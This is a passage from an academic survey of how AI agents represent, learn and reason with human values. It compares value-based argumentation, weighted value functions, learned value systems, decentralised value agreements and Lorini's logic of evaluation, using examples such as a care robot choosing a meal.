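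Luo and colleagues use argumentation to combine such observations. The first accident gives the robot two arguments, "the user cares about the cup" and "the user cares about the coffee". These attack each other because Luo and colleagues assume that each observed emotion concerns only one value, so the robot accepts neither. The second accident adds a "blocking argument", that the user does not care about the cup, which defeats the cup argument. The coffee argument then has no attacker, so the robot accepts it. Further observations may change the result.

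The method can only find values that the robot has considered. If the user was worried about stains on the carpet, the robot would still infer that the user valued the coffee, since an empty cup leaves no stain either. Blocking arguments are also too powerful. They attack arguments for a value, but nothing attacks them in return, so one calm reaction outweighs any number of upset ones. If the user didn't react to the empty cup falling because they were tired or distracted, the robot would permanently conclude that they don't care about cups.

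Barak would present the same difficulty. A robot that watched him during his depression would see no joy when things went well for Abby and no distress when they went badly, so it would conclude that he does not value the relationship. That conclusion is right on a surface-account but may be wrong on a layer-account. His statement that he still values the relationship would not count, because the method uses only his emotional reactions.

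Luo and colleagues say that values in their model are similar to goals and desires, and each is a simple statement that is true or false in a given state. The robot has learned that the user wanted coffee in a cup that morning, which is not a value in the usual sense of an abstract, lasting standard. To learn a value such as comfort or thrift, it would have to find what many such reactions have in common. The proposal does not cover that step, and Luo and colleagues leave the ranking of a person's values to future work. They describe a method for building a formal model and report no experiments with people or robots.

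## Values as functions that can be computed and learned

Researchers in value awareness engineering try to build agents that explicitly represent human values and can reason about them. They usually treat a value as a function that assigns a number to a situation, action or plan according to how well it serves that value. Cranefield and colleagues' meal robot already used such numbers, but its designer set them by hand. Researchers have since tried to learn the numbers from people, along with each value's relative importance, which Luo and colleagues' emotion-based method left out.

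### From an abstract value to a property a program can check

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a *taxonomy*, a graph whose nodes run from abstract to concrete. Label nodes carry names such as "fairness". Property nodes are always at the bottom and contain conditions that a program can check. A node may have several parents, so "equal treatment" can come under both equality and social justice. The taxonomy resembles the value hierarchy of value sensitive design, but a program can use it while running.

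Their example is uHelp, an app people use to ask their social network for everyday help. Its first users were a community of single mothers, who understood fairness as balanced give and take. One property checks this by comparing the number of requests a member makes with the number of times others choose her to help. This could penalise someone who often volunteers but is never picked, so a second property counts her offers instead. In a later community that supported older people, who need help but seldom volunteer, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

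Each node also has an importance, here from −1 (opposition) to 1. A parent's importance is the average of its children's, so it cannot exceed that of its most important child. Communities that share a taxonomy can assign different importance to its nodes. For example, the community for older people assigns 0 to both give-and-take properties and 0.9 to the even division of work.

To measure how well a community's behaviour serves fairness, the program multiplies each property's importance by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it. It then adds the results and divides by the number of properties. Suppose proportionate requests have an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even division has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9:

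(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

This number is hard to interpret alone. A community that fully satisfied both properties would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance.

The score also depends on whether someone has written the properties correctly. Osman and d'Inverno want members to ask for help no more than they offer it, but their formula requires members to ask more than they offer, and satisfaction rises as the ratio of requests to offers grows. A program using this formula would give its best scores to the behaviour the mothers wanted to prevent.

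### How well a norm serves a value

A similar calculation can assess a rule. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, build on earlier work by Carles Sierra and colleagues. They treat a norm as something that changes the moves available in a model of the world, or the results of those moves. Under a 20% income tax, for example, payday adds only 80% of a salary to someone's money. The measure has three steps:

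1. List every path, or sequence of moves, that the norm allows.
2. Give each move a number from −1 to 1 for how much better or worse the new state is by the value's standard, and average these numbers along each path.
3. Average the results over all the paths.

In symbols, the alignment of norm *n* with value *v* is

*D*(*n*, *v*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ<sub>*p*∈*P*</sub> (1/|*p*|) Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *R*<sub>*v*</sub>(*s*<sub>*d*</sub>, *s′*<sub>*d*</sub>)

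where *P* is the set of allowed paths, |*p*| is the number of moves in path *p*, and *R*<sub>*v*</sub> compares the states before and after move *d*.

Barez and Torr apply this to a driverless car. A norm that makes the car always drive slowly keeps it in a safe state. Nothing changes, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0. A norm that lets the car drive fast when safe allows a path from a safe state to an unsafe one (−0.2) and then to an accident (−0.4). That path averages −0.3. They report about −0.22 over four paths but do not list the paths. The slow norm is better aligned with safety by either figure.

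Averaging can hide how bad an outcome is. If the car made eight uneventful moves before the same two bad ones, the path would score −0.06, although the accident would be just as serious. The measure also treats all paths as equally likely, so a probable crash counts no more than an unlikely one. Barez and Torr acknowledge this simplification. They add that nobody can list all the paths in a large model, and that the measure still needs testing in practice.

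### One grounding, two value systems

In this approach, a grounding is a list of functions, one for each value. Given an option *e*, the functions return the numbers *A*<sub>1</sub>(*e*), …, *A*<sub>*m*</sub>(*e*). A value system ranks the options, and most researchers represent it by giving each value a weight and adding up:

*w*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>(*e*) + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub>*A*<sub>*m*</sub>(*e*)

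The option with the highest total wins. People who share a grounding agree on how well each option serves each value, but they may still weight the values differently.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a driver choosing between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway. Efficiency is the negative of travel time, and sustainability is a fuel cost. One driver, Lena, might give efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, while another, Tom, might give it four times the weight.

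| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Lena's total (weights 2 and 1) | Tom's total (weights 4 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | **−9.2** |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | **−5.4** | −9.6 |

Lena takes the highway and Tom drives through the city. The city route scores 0.3 higher on efficiency and 0.8 lower on sustainability, so it is better overall only if efficiency is weighted more than 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, times as heavily as sustainability. Lena cares more about efficiency than sustainability, but not by that much, so she chooses the less efficient route. If she simply followed a ranking of the two values, she would drive through the city.

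As with the meal robot, the result depends on the units. If the researchers measured fuel in units half as large, Tom would switch to the highway without having changed his weights.

### Learning groundings and weights

The same study learns a value system in two steps, which use different evidence. The first step learns the grounding through preference-based reinforcement learning. Experts compare pairs of *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) with respect to one value at a time. They also say how much better one trajectory is, as a number *y* between 0 and 1:

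*y* = e<sup>*A*(τ)</sup> / (e<sup>*A*(τ)</sup> + e<sup>*A*(τ′)</sup>)

A *y* of 0.5 means that trajectories τ and τ′ serve the value equally well. Comparing the city route with the highway would give 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network then learns a function *A* that reproduces the experts' answers. The experts have to give amounts because the program will later add the values together. With only a ranking of the routes for each value, the program could not calculate whether the fuel saved made up for the time lost.

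The second step infers a particular agent's weights from its behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with some weights and computes how an agent with those weights would act. It compares how often this agent and the real one take each action in each state, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Behaviour alone would be poor evidence for the first step, because if someone always picks *a* over *b* and *c*, their choices don't show which of *b* and *c* they consider better.

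The researchers tested both steps in two simulations. They measured accuracy as the share of randomly chosen trajectory pairs that the learned functions compare the same way the simulated agent does.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A high-rise fire with 1,200 possible states | 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai |
| Values | Professionalism, and "proximity" (saving lives at all costs) | Sustainability, comfort and efficiency |
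| Comparisons for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy with a learned grounding and the true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with both learned | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The program recovered the weights almost exactly in the firefighting simulation, but sometimes failed to in Roadworld. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, and the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Both sets of weights lead to the same routes, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. An assistant with the inferred weights would serve this driver well in Shanghai, but might choose routes the driver would not in a city where the fastest roads burned the most fuel. It would also be wrong if it told the driver that the route reflected their concern for the environment.

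The conditions were favourable because the simulated agents actually chose by adding up weighted values, and the program calculated the experts' answers from the true functions, so those answers contained no human error. The second step also used each agent's complete decision rule, whereas a real application would have only a sample of trips.

### Groups within a society

A single set of weights may represent nobody well if people differ. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, therefore learn one shared grounding and several sets of weights. Their program assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, refits each group's weights, and repeats. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions. The program is designed to find weights that represent people accurately and groups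 that differ clearly from one another.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. One set of weights matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices, two sets matched 81.5%, and three matched 84.5%. These figures appear to describe the same choices that the program learned from. The researchers preferred the version with three groups.

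| Average group size | Main weights | Choices matched | Trip purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% on business |
| 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% on business |
| 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% | 16% shopping |

Among all travellers, 9% were on business and 8% were shopping. Business travellers were concentrated in the time group and shoppers in the cost group. The program had no information about the purpose of the trips, so this pattern is some independent support for the groups.

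The comfort group is harder to interpret. The researchers, not the travellers, decided what served each value. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both more frequent trains and fewer changes. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both counts, they did not constrain how the program compared comfort. With only one group, the program put 99% of the weight on comfort, possibly because these unconstrained comparisons could be set to fit choices that time and cost did not explain. "Comfort" may therefore include other things that travellers cared about.

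*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the clustering to sequences of decisions. The program also learns how to act for each group. During training, agents compare trajectories from the program's own attempts, so their feedback covers situations it will encounter. In a simulated society of 15 firefighters, the program matched 96.8% of preferences in test comparisons, up from 91.5% for the earlier clustering method. For 28 simulated drivers who valued achievement, safety and comfort, the figure rose from 77.1% to 90.8%. The drivers had 14 different value systems, but the program found only four to six groups, so some drivers shared weights that differed slightly from their own.

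### Agreements without a central authority

In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), agents form groups themselves, without the single program that clustering needs to collect everybody's preferences. Each agent has ratings of how well every option serves every value, a set of weights, and limits on how far it will concede. The agents change their ratings and weights until they agree, whereas joint acceptance by argument involves looking for conclusions that people share despite their different rankings.

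1. Each agent links to others whose ratings and weights are within both agents' limits.
2. In each round, it moves its numbers towards those of its linked neighbours, while a second adjustment pulls them back towards its original position.
3. It drops links to agents that are now too far away and may add links to agents that have come within range.
4. Agents that stay connected, directly or through others, converge on the same ratings and weights.

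An agent resists changes more strongly for values it considers important. If its original rating is *x*<sub>0</sub> and the value has weight *w*, its resistance to a new rating *x* is ((*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *w*))². For example, two friends rate the safety of a private car at 7 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and give safety weights of 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. If they form a group of two, their total resistance is lowest at a rating of 3.8, which is much closer to the second friend's rating than the midpoint of 5 is. The first friend could move the result to 5 by claiming a weight of 0.6, so this method rewards exaggeration, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues' framework does.

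The limits also do not cap how far an agent moves in total, because in step 3 it compares its current position with its neighbours' current positions, not with its starting point. Five agents that start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a limit of 1.5 could gradually all move to 2. The first and last would then have moved by 2, which is more than their limit.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the estimated value systems of 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The strictest limits gave 45 groups, many with only one member, and loosening them reduced the number to eight, then three, then one. With eight groups, the proposal to become the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands came first in one group and last in another, a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden. In a second test with data from 36 European countries,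 the method produced 11, two or one groups, depending on the limits.

Agents in smaller groups generally had to concede less than under an existing method that produces one agreement for everyone. However, the researchers based the limits on compromise on the distances between participants, instead of asking people how far they would go. They also let every agent contact every other, so they did not test how well the method works when agents know only a few neighbours.

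### The values that language-model agents display

*Agent-ValueBench* measures values in agents that were not designed around explicit value weights. Each agent consists of a large language model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools and runs its actions. The benchmark contains 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments and draws its values from 28 psychological value systems, which have 332 dimensions in total.

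In every task, two values conflict, but the agent is not told this. Psychologists checked the tasks, along with two sample solutions for each, one favouring each value. Another language model then compares the agent's actions with a list of behaviours for each value and scores each behaviour 0, 1 or 2. *Adherence* is the weighted average score for a value. *Priority* ranks values by which one scores higher when two conflict. Adherence and priority can differ, since an agent may serve both values well in a task and still favour one.

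The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and four harnesses, in more than 60,000 runs. With the simplest harness, the models were very similar. On what appears to be a ten-point scale, their average adherence ranged from 5.94 to 6.27 for a set of moral values and from 5.16 to 6.17 for Schwartz's basic values. Care or loyalty ranked first among the moral values for 11 of the 14 models. On an inventory of values in everyday life, privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14. Part of this similarity may come from the test itself, because the tasks and scoring lists were the same for every model.

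Changing the harness changed the agents' value profiles, and adding "skills" (packaged instructions the agent can use) changed them more. GPT-5.4 also showed different priorities when it answered multiple-choice questions than when it acted on equivalent tasks.

A high score for security means that the agent's actions matched the list of behaviours for security. These scores are not evidence that the agent contains a separate representation of its values, because the actions could result from habits learned in training, from the harness's instructions or from the tools available. If a profile changes with the harness while the model stays the same, it describes the whole system rather than fixed priorities inside the model. Even in Roadworld, where the simulated drivers did have weights, their behaviour did not reveal which weights they had. Consistent behaviour would count towards having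 a value on Jahn and Beck's surface-account, but it would not be enough on their layer-account.

### Values that people refuse to trade

If an agent uses a weighted sum of values, a large enough gain in safety can override a care-home resident's refusal to be filmed. Putting a very large weight on privacy only raises the gain in safety needed to override the refusal.

Suppose filming the resident lowers privacy by 1, and each minute saved raises safety by 1. To refuse to film even when filming would save 10,000 minutes, the program must weight privacy at least 10,000 times as heavily as safety. It would then also reject an intrusion one hundredth as serious unless this saved at least 100 minutes. The resident might happily accept that smaller intrusion to save five minutes, but no choice of weights on this scale would make the program accept it and still refuse to film.

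Osman and d'Inverno's model has the same difficulty. It allows a property that forbids an action outright, such as lying. But if lying completely violates that property while two equally important ones are fully satisfied, the average is still two thirds of the maximum.

Weighted sums also cannot represent the preferences of some people who want a minimum of every value. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. Someone who insists on at least 3 for each value chooses the third option. No weights can produce this choice, because if the weights add up to 1, the third option always scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5. The society of simulated drivers and firefighters could not reveal this problem, because the researchers gave every agent a value system made of weights.

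In the Swiss train data, which come from real people, a model that ignored values and only predicted choices matched 96.4% of the choices, compared with 84.5% for the three groups. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than linear weights over simple values. Addition may not be the cause of the gap, because the value-free model had the same network architecture but dropped the requirement that each component match the meaning of time, cost or comfort. Small differences in meaning can matter a great deal. In an example from the same paper, two groundings rank three options identically for each value, but weights can reproduce a person's overall ranking with only one of them. Travellers also routinely trade time, cost and comfort, so the data provide little evidence about refusals to trade.

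*Learning the Value Systems of Agents* suggests replacing the sum with a neural network, which could represent more complicated preferences but would be harder to interpret. It also suggests weights that change with the context, since a driver might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas. For the camera, a rule could set the weight of safety to zero whenever a resident has refused filming. The program would then comply with the refusal, but such a rule would be hard to learn by observation. If nobody has ever offered the resident a faster rescue in exchange for accepting a camera, their past choices are equally consistent with a refusal and with a high weight on privacy.

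## The same decision under each representation

The care robot's choice of a meal is small enough to work through in several formalisms. Cranefield and colleagues expressed the effects of the four meals as numbers. The table below reduces these effects to yes or no so that they can also be used in formalisms without numbers.

| Meal | Desired | Healthy | Cheap | Sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
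| Local pizza | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Multinational's pizza | Yes | No | No | No |
| Frozen meal | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toast | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### With ranked values

In a value-based argumentation framework, each meal has one argument in its favor. The arguments for the two pizzas appeal to desire, the argument for the frozen meal appeals to health, and the argument for toast appeals to wealth. The robot will serve only one meal, so each of these arguments attacks the other three. A fifth argument, that the robot should not buy from the multinational, appeals to sustainability and attacks the argument for that company's pizza.

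If the user ranks desire first, the other values' attacks on the pizzas fail, and the pizza arguments defeat the frozen meal and toast. The two pizza arguments also defeat each other because they share a value, which gives two preferred extensions, one for each pizza. Both contain the sustainability argument, since nothing attacks it, so the robot could accept that it should not buy from the multinational and still buy from it.

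Someone who ranks desire first would probably still use sustainability to choose between two equally desirable pizzas. The framework does not allow this, because the ranking only determines whether each attack succeeds. If the user prefers desire to sustainability, the sustainability attack fails completely. Adding a second argument for the local pizza, based on sustainability, would not help, because the argument for the multinational's pizza would defeat it and the framework does not combine the weight of two arguments for the same meal.

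Another argument from desire, such as the user's preference for the local company's crust, would break the tie. Similarly, for frameworks with two values, Bench-Capon advises making an argument indefensible by attacking it with another that has the same value. Bench-Capon calls a tie like this a dilemma that offers "no rational grounds" for choosing. Here there is a good reason to choose the local pizza, but it belongs to a lower-ranked value. Kim and colleagues' definition excludes such ties by banning cycles of attacks among arguments with the same value.

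If the user ranks sustainability first and desire second, the sustainability argument defeats the one for the multinational's pizza. The local pizza then has no successful attacker, and the robot serves it. The four values have 24 strict rankings, which lead to these results:

| Position of the values | Rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health above desire and wealth | 8 | Frozen meal |
| Wealth above desire and health | 8 | Toast |
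| Sustainability first, desire second | 2 | Local pizza |
| Desire first | 6 | Tie between the pizzas |

### With unranked values

In Lorini's logic of evaluation, one meal is at least as good as another if it satisfies every value the other satisfies. Suppose the robot's values are that a meal be desired, healthy, cheap and sustainable. The local pizza is desired and sustainable, while the multinational's is only desired, so the local pizza is better. The logic allows this comparison because it uses all the values each meal satisfies, whereas the argumentation framework handles one attack at a time.

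The local pizza, the frozen meal and toast remain. Each satisfies a value that the other two do not, so they are incomparable and the robot can rationally choose any of them. All three are sustainable, so the robot can rationally choose a sustainable meal but not an unsustainable one. It can also rationally choose a desired meal, or a healthy one, but not a meal that is both. Lorini proves that an agent's rational choices can always be combined if some situation satisfies all its values, but no meal on this menu does.

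The result depends on what counts as cheap. In the published figures, only the local pizza costs more than 10 points of wealth, so if "cheap" means at most 10 points, the other three meals are cheap. The multinational's pizza is then no longer worse than the local one, because it is cheap and the local one is not. Toast is ruled out because the frozen meal is also cheap and sustainable, and is healthy too. The logic contains no numbers, but the designer needs a numerical threshold to decide which meals are cheap.

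Lorini's proposed variant, which counts satisfied values, would not settle the original choice either, since each of the three remaining meals satisfies two values. As with Mary's party, adding values cannot make incomparable options comparable, so the robot would have to drop some values. If the user stopped caring about health and wealth, the local pizza would satisfy both remaining values and be the only best choice.

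### With weighted shortfalls

Cranefield and colleagues' formula normally selects a single meal. With their published figures, the result is the frozen meal, but the calculation requires 28 numbers: the effect of each meal on each value, and each value's target, current level and salience.

The choice between the three sustainable meals depends on these numbers, not on the formula. Suppose each "yes" in the first table adds 10 points to a value and each "no" adds nothing, and that every target is 100, every level is 50 and every salience is 1. The three sustainable meals then score 8,200 each and the multinational's pizza scores 9,100, where lower is better. The formula therefore rejects the same meal as the logic and leaves the other three tied.

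This tie breaks only if the levels or saliences differ. If a value is *x* points below its target, where *x* is at least 10, raising it by 10 reduces the total by 20*x* − 100. With equal saliences, the robot therefore serves the meal that helps whichever of desire, health and wealth is furthest below its target, so the levels work like a ranking that changes after every meal. For example, if health falls to 40, the frozen meal scores 9,100 and the other two sustainable meals score 9,300.

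If sustainability has already reached its target, further gains don't change the score, so the two pizzas tie again in this simplified version. This can happen even if sustainability has a very high salience, whereas in the argumentation framework the tie arises because the user ranks sustainability below desire.

### Comparing the approaches

Value sensitive design happens before the robot has to choose, so it does not produce a choice for a particular evening. For example, a design team might remove the multinational from the robot's list of suppliers. The robot would then never order from it, even if the local company closed.

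| | Value sensitive design | Value-based argumentation | Weighted shortfalls | Logic of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Everyone affected, including non-users | Any audience, one ranking at a time | The user's, as the designer estimates them | Each agent's own |
| Conflict | People settle it during design | The higher-ranked value wins | Gains can offset losses | Options may stay incomparable |
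| Change of values | A new round of design | A new ranking | Levels change during use; targets stay fixed | Lorini defines adding a value, but not dropping one |
| Explanation | In the design documents | The winning argument and the ranking | The values furthest behind | The values each option satisfies |
| New goals | Requirements for designers | Only with rules that link values to goals | None | Situations worth aiming for |
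| Main cost | Interviews and tests | Finding the ranking, or considering all of them | Many numbers | Exponential time for general reasoning |

Deciding whose values count is harder when several people have to share a meal. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies groups in which each agent has its own strict ranking. Suppose three residents all put sustainability first, but rank the other values differently:

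| Resident | Ranking after sustainability | Meal if alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | Desire, health, wealth | Local pizza |
| Second | Health, wealth, desire | Frozen meal |
| Third | Wealth, desire, health | Toast |

Morgan and Wyner describe two ways to combine such views, merging the rankings or merging the graphs of arguments. With majority voting, neither works here. Two residents prefer desire to health, two prefer health to wealth, and two prefer wealth to desire, so the majority has no consistent ranking. In the merged graph, the local pizza defeats the frozen meal, the frozen meal defeats toast, and toast defeats the local pizza. The only preferred extension contains the sustainability argument and no meal. A weighted total would avoid this deadlock but would require comparing numbers between people. A design team could instead ask whether the residents need to eat the same thing.

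The approaches also support different explanations. If the user ranks health first, an argumentation-based robot can cite that ranking to explain the frozen meal. A robot using Lorini's logic can explain why the frozen meal was acceptable, but not why it chose that meal over toast. With numbers, the robot can also state what the user gave up. Winikoff and colleagues' program can explain that it chose the kitchen's coffee, despite the poorer quality, because the kitchen was closer and its coffee was cheaper.

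Although the user's values can be ranked in 24 ways, the robot may not need to ask for the full ranking. To choose the frozen meal, it only has to know that the user ranks health above both desire and wealth. To choose the local pizza, it has to know that the user ranks sustainability above desire, and desire above both health and wealth.

Similarly, Lorini's exponential lower bound is for arbitrary formulas. Comparing four meals on four values takes at most 48 simple checks.

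### Can values create goals?

The shortfall formula only compares plans for a goal the robot already has. If the user's health is far below its target, the robot may choose a healthy dinner, but the formula will never lead it to suggest a walk. The usual BDI cycle has a similar gap. As Agiollo and Omicini describe it, an option-generation function produces desires from the agent's beliefs and intentions, and a filter turns the achievable ones into intentions. Values count as desires rather than as a separate input.

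Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, derive goals from values:

1. The agent gives each value a weight for how important it is.
2. It gives each proposition a weight for each value, or marks the value as irrelevant to it.
3. A proposition passes if none of its weights is below the agent's weight for the same value.
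4. The agent's goal is to make propositions that pass true and those that fail false.

Suppose the robot applies this to the propositions "the user eats toast", "the user eats the frozen meal" and so on, using the published effects as weights. The user sets a weight of −5 for health and 0 for sustainability, and the other two values are irrelevant. Toast fails because its effect on health is −10, and the multinational's pizza fails because its effect on sustainability is −5. The frozen meal and the local pizza pass. The user will eat only one, so the robot needs another method to choose between these two possible goals.

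The filter can represent a refusal to trade, since even a large gain in desire cannot make up for a failure on health. However, it uses one number for both a value's importance and the minimum standard for that value. Someone may consider health extremely important and still accept an occasional pizza, but in this model a high weight for health would rule the pizza out.

### What does treating values as attitudes add?

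Three arguments for treating values as mental attitudes are that other agents can reason about them, that they interact with beliefs, and that agents can revise them. The main argument against is that a preference ordering may produce the same choices.

This objection is correct for a fixed menu. A robot could store only the ordering that Lorini's logic produced, which ranks the local pizza above the multinational's and leaves every other pair incomparable. It would have the same options to choose from as a robot with the four values.

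One can also construct a set of values from an ordering. For each option *w*, one defines the value "being at least as good as *w*". If *v* is at least as good as *w*, it satisfies every value that *w* satisfies, because the ordering is transitive. Conversely, *w* satisfies its own value, so any option that satisfies every value *w* satisfies must be at least as good as *w*. Therefore, one cannot tell by observing an agent's choices from a fixed menu whether it has values or just an ordering. Lorini uses a similar construction to prove that the axioms are complete.

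For the four meals, this construction gives the values "desired", "healthy", "cheap" and "the local pizza". A "loyal" robot with these values has the same ordering as the original "green" robot, although it does not value sustainability at all. The only difference is that the green robot would explain preferring the local pizza by saying it is sustainable, while the loyal robot would say it is local.

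The difference affects behaviour once the facts change. If the multinational starts making sustainable pizza, the green robot finds the two pizzas equally good, while the loyal robot still prefers the local one. The stored ordering does not determine which response is right. Morgan and Wyner similarly argue that asking why someone prefers apples to oranges may reveal that they care about taste, which is more useful to know than the preference itself.

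A preference ordering could reproduce either robot's response if it covered every possible combination of features instead of four particular meals, because it would then include a sustainable pizza from the multinational. But four yes-or-no features already have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024, so a short list of values is easier to store and explain.

#### Revising values

An agent can revise its preferences as well as its values, so the ability to be revised does not set values apart. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) defines operations that act directly on preference orders to revise or give up attitudes. One of them, natural contraction, changes the order as little as possible.

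Adding a value does not require a record of the old ones either, because Lorini's operation computes the new ordering from the old ordering and the set of situations that satisfy the new value. If the green and loyal robots both add the value "quick to prepare", their orderings remain identical to each other.

Dropping a value is different. The simplest way is to remove it and apply the definition of the ordering again. Suppose both robots stop valuing cheapness:

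| | Values that toast satisfies | Values that the multinational's pizza satisfies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green robot | Sustainable | Desired | Incomparable |
| Loyal robot | None | Desired | The pizza is better |

If these are the only two meals left in town, the green robot may serve either, while the loyal robot must serve the pizza. They started with the same ordering and dropped the same value, but ended with different preferences. Any rule that revises only the ordering would give both robots the same result, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

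#### Values, knowledge and other agents

The best meals also depend on what the robot knows. If it learns that the local company has closed, the multinational's pizza joins the frozen meal and toast among the best options, because no available meal is better than it. A robot with a stored ordering could reach the same result by ignoring the local pizza.

Lorini's logic has an odd consequence when the local company is closed. The robot then knows that a meal is desired if and only if it is unsustainable. It values a desired meal, so by the rule about equivalent propositions it also values the meal's being unsustainable, while still valuing its being sustainable. This does not change the robot's choices, but "I value unsustainable food" would be a bad explanation of them.

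Agents can use each other's values to predict choices. In Lorini's example of two robots at a blocked charging station, if each robot knows the relevant facts and both robots' values, it also knows that the other can rationally choose to remove the obstacle. A shopping agent that knows the green robot's values could predict its preferences on an unfamiliar menu. But in Lorini's language, one agent can also know another's preferences, so prediction alone does not require values to be a separate attitude.

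In surveys on explanations, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that people strongly favoured those with valuings. The program that generated these explanations produces valuings from stored preferences over options with annotated effects, without a separate attitude of valuing, so the surveys do not settle whether an agent needs one.

Most of the advantages in these examples come from storing values separately from the ordering of options, which argumentation frameworks and the shortfall formula also do. The attitude view also lets an agent place values inside other attitudes, such as beliefs. Ana's assistant could believe that her brother values her health and that he does not know how much she values thrift. From these beliefs, it could work out why his advice to walk fails to persuade her. A list of Ana's own weights could not represent these beliefs.

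### Combining the approaches

Tzeng and Dignum divide aligning AI with human values into six tasks: defining values, modelling them, using them in decisions, making the result understandable, checking it, and adapting to change. Value sensitive design helps mainly with the first task and the formal methods mainly with the second and third, so it is natural to combine them.

Cranefield and colleagues' value tree follows van de Poel's hierarchy, with Schwartz's broad groups at the top, concrete values such as the user's health below them, and goals such as serving a healthy meal at the bottom. But the values come from Schwartz's theory and an invented scenario. In a full design process, designers would also interview residents, relatives and care staff, and could discover a value that the tree lacks, such as eating together.

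The program could treat a resident's refusal to eat meat, as recorded in such interviews, as a condition that every plan must meet, but treat cost and enjoyment as quantities to trade off. Luo and colleagues' pharmacy robot makes a similar division, checking plans in modal logic before comparing them by argument.

Combining methods can also introduce errors. Suppose the robot first uses the yes-or-no table to discard the multinational's pizza as worse than the local one, then applies the shortfall formula to the rest. The table does not record that the multinational's pizza is cheaper. When only desire is well below its target, the full figures favour that pizza, but the robot has already discarded it.

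Values can also enter too early, while an agent is still choosing its premises. Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, use a filter like the one for goals to select the propositions from which an agent builds its arguments. This models motivated reasoning, in which people argue from premises that suit their values, and makes it possible to trace a disagreement back to those values. But the filter does not check whether a proposition is true, so a robot that used it to make decisions might leave out the fact that pizza is unhealthy because its user loves pizza. Bench-Capon's rule that facts outrank all values could not prevent this, because the fact would never enter the debate.

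Contextual argumentation for value-based assessment is a more extensive combination, which McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate in *CAVA* with a garden sprinkler. Like a value hierarchy, their model links abstract values to things a program can observe. The value "functioning" depends on whether the garden gets watered, and "conservation" depends on how much water the sprinkler uses. The system ranks functioning higher, so it turns the sprinkler on. Designers can also leave some values unranked if they consider them incomparable.

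The model adapts through *contexts*, each of which is a set of conditions and the changes to make when they hold. For example, a drought context could rank conservation above functioning. If two contexts conflict, the one with more specific conditions takes priority, so a context for a drought with newly sown grass could restore the original ranking. This rule does not resolve conflicts in which neither context is more specific. If designers had written one context for droughts and another for new grass, but none for both together, the rule would not determine whether to water the lawn.
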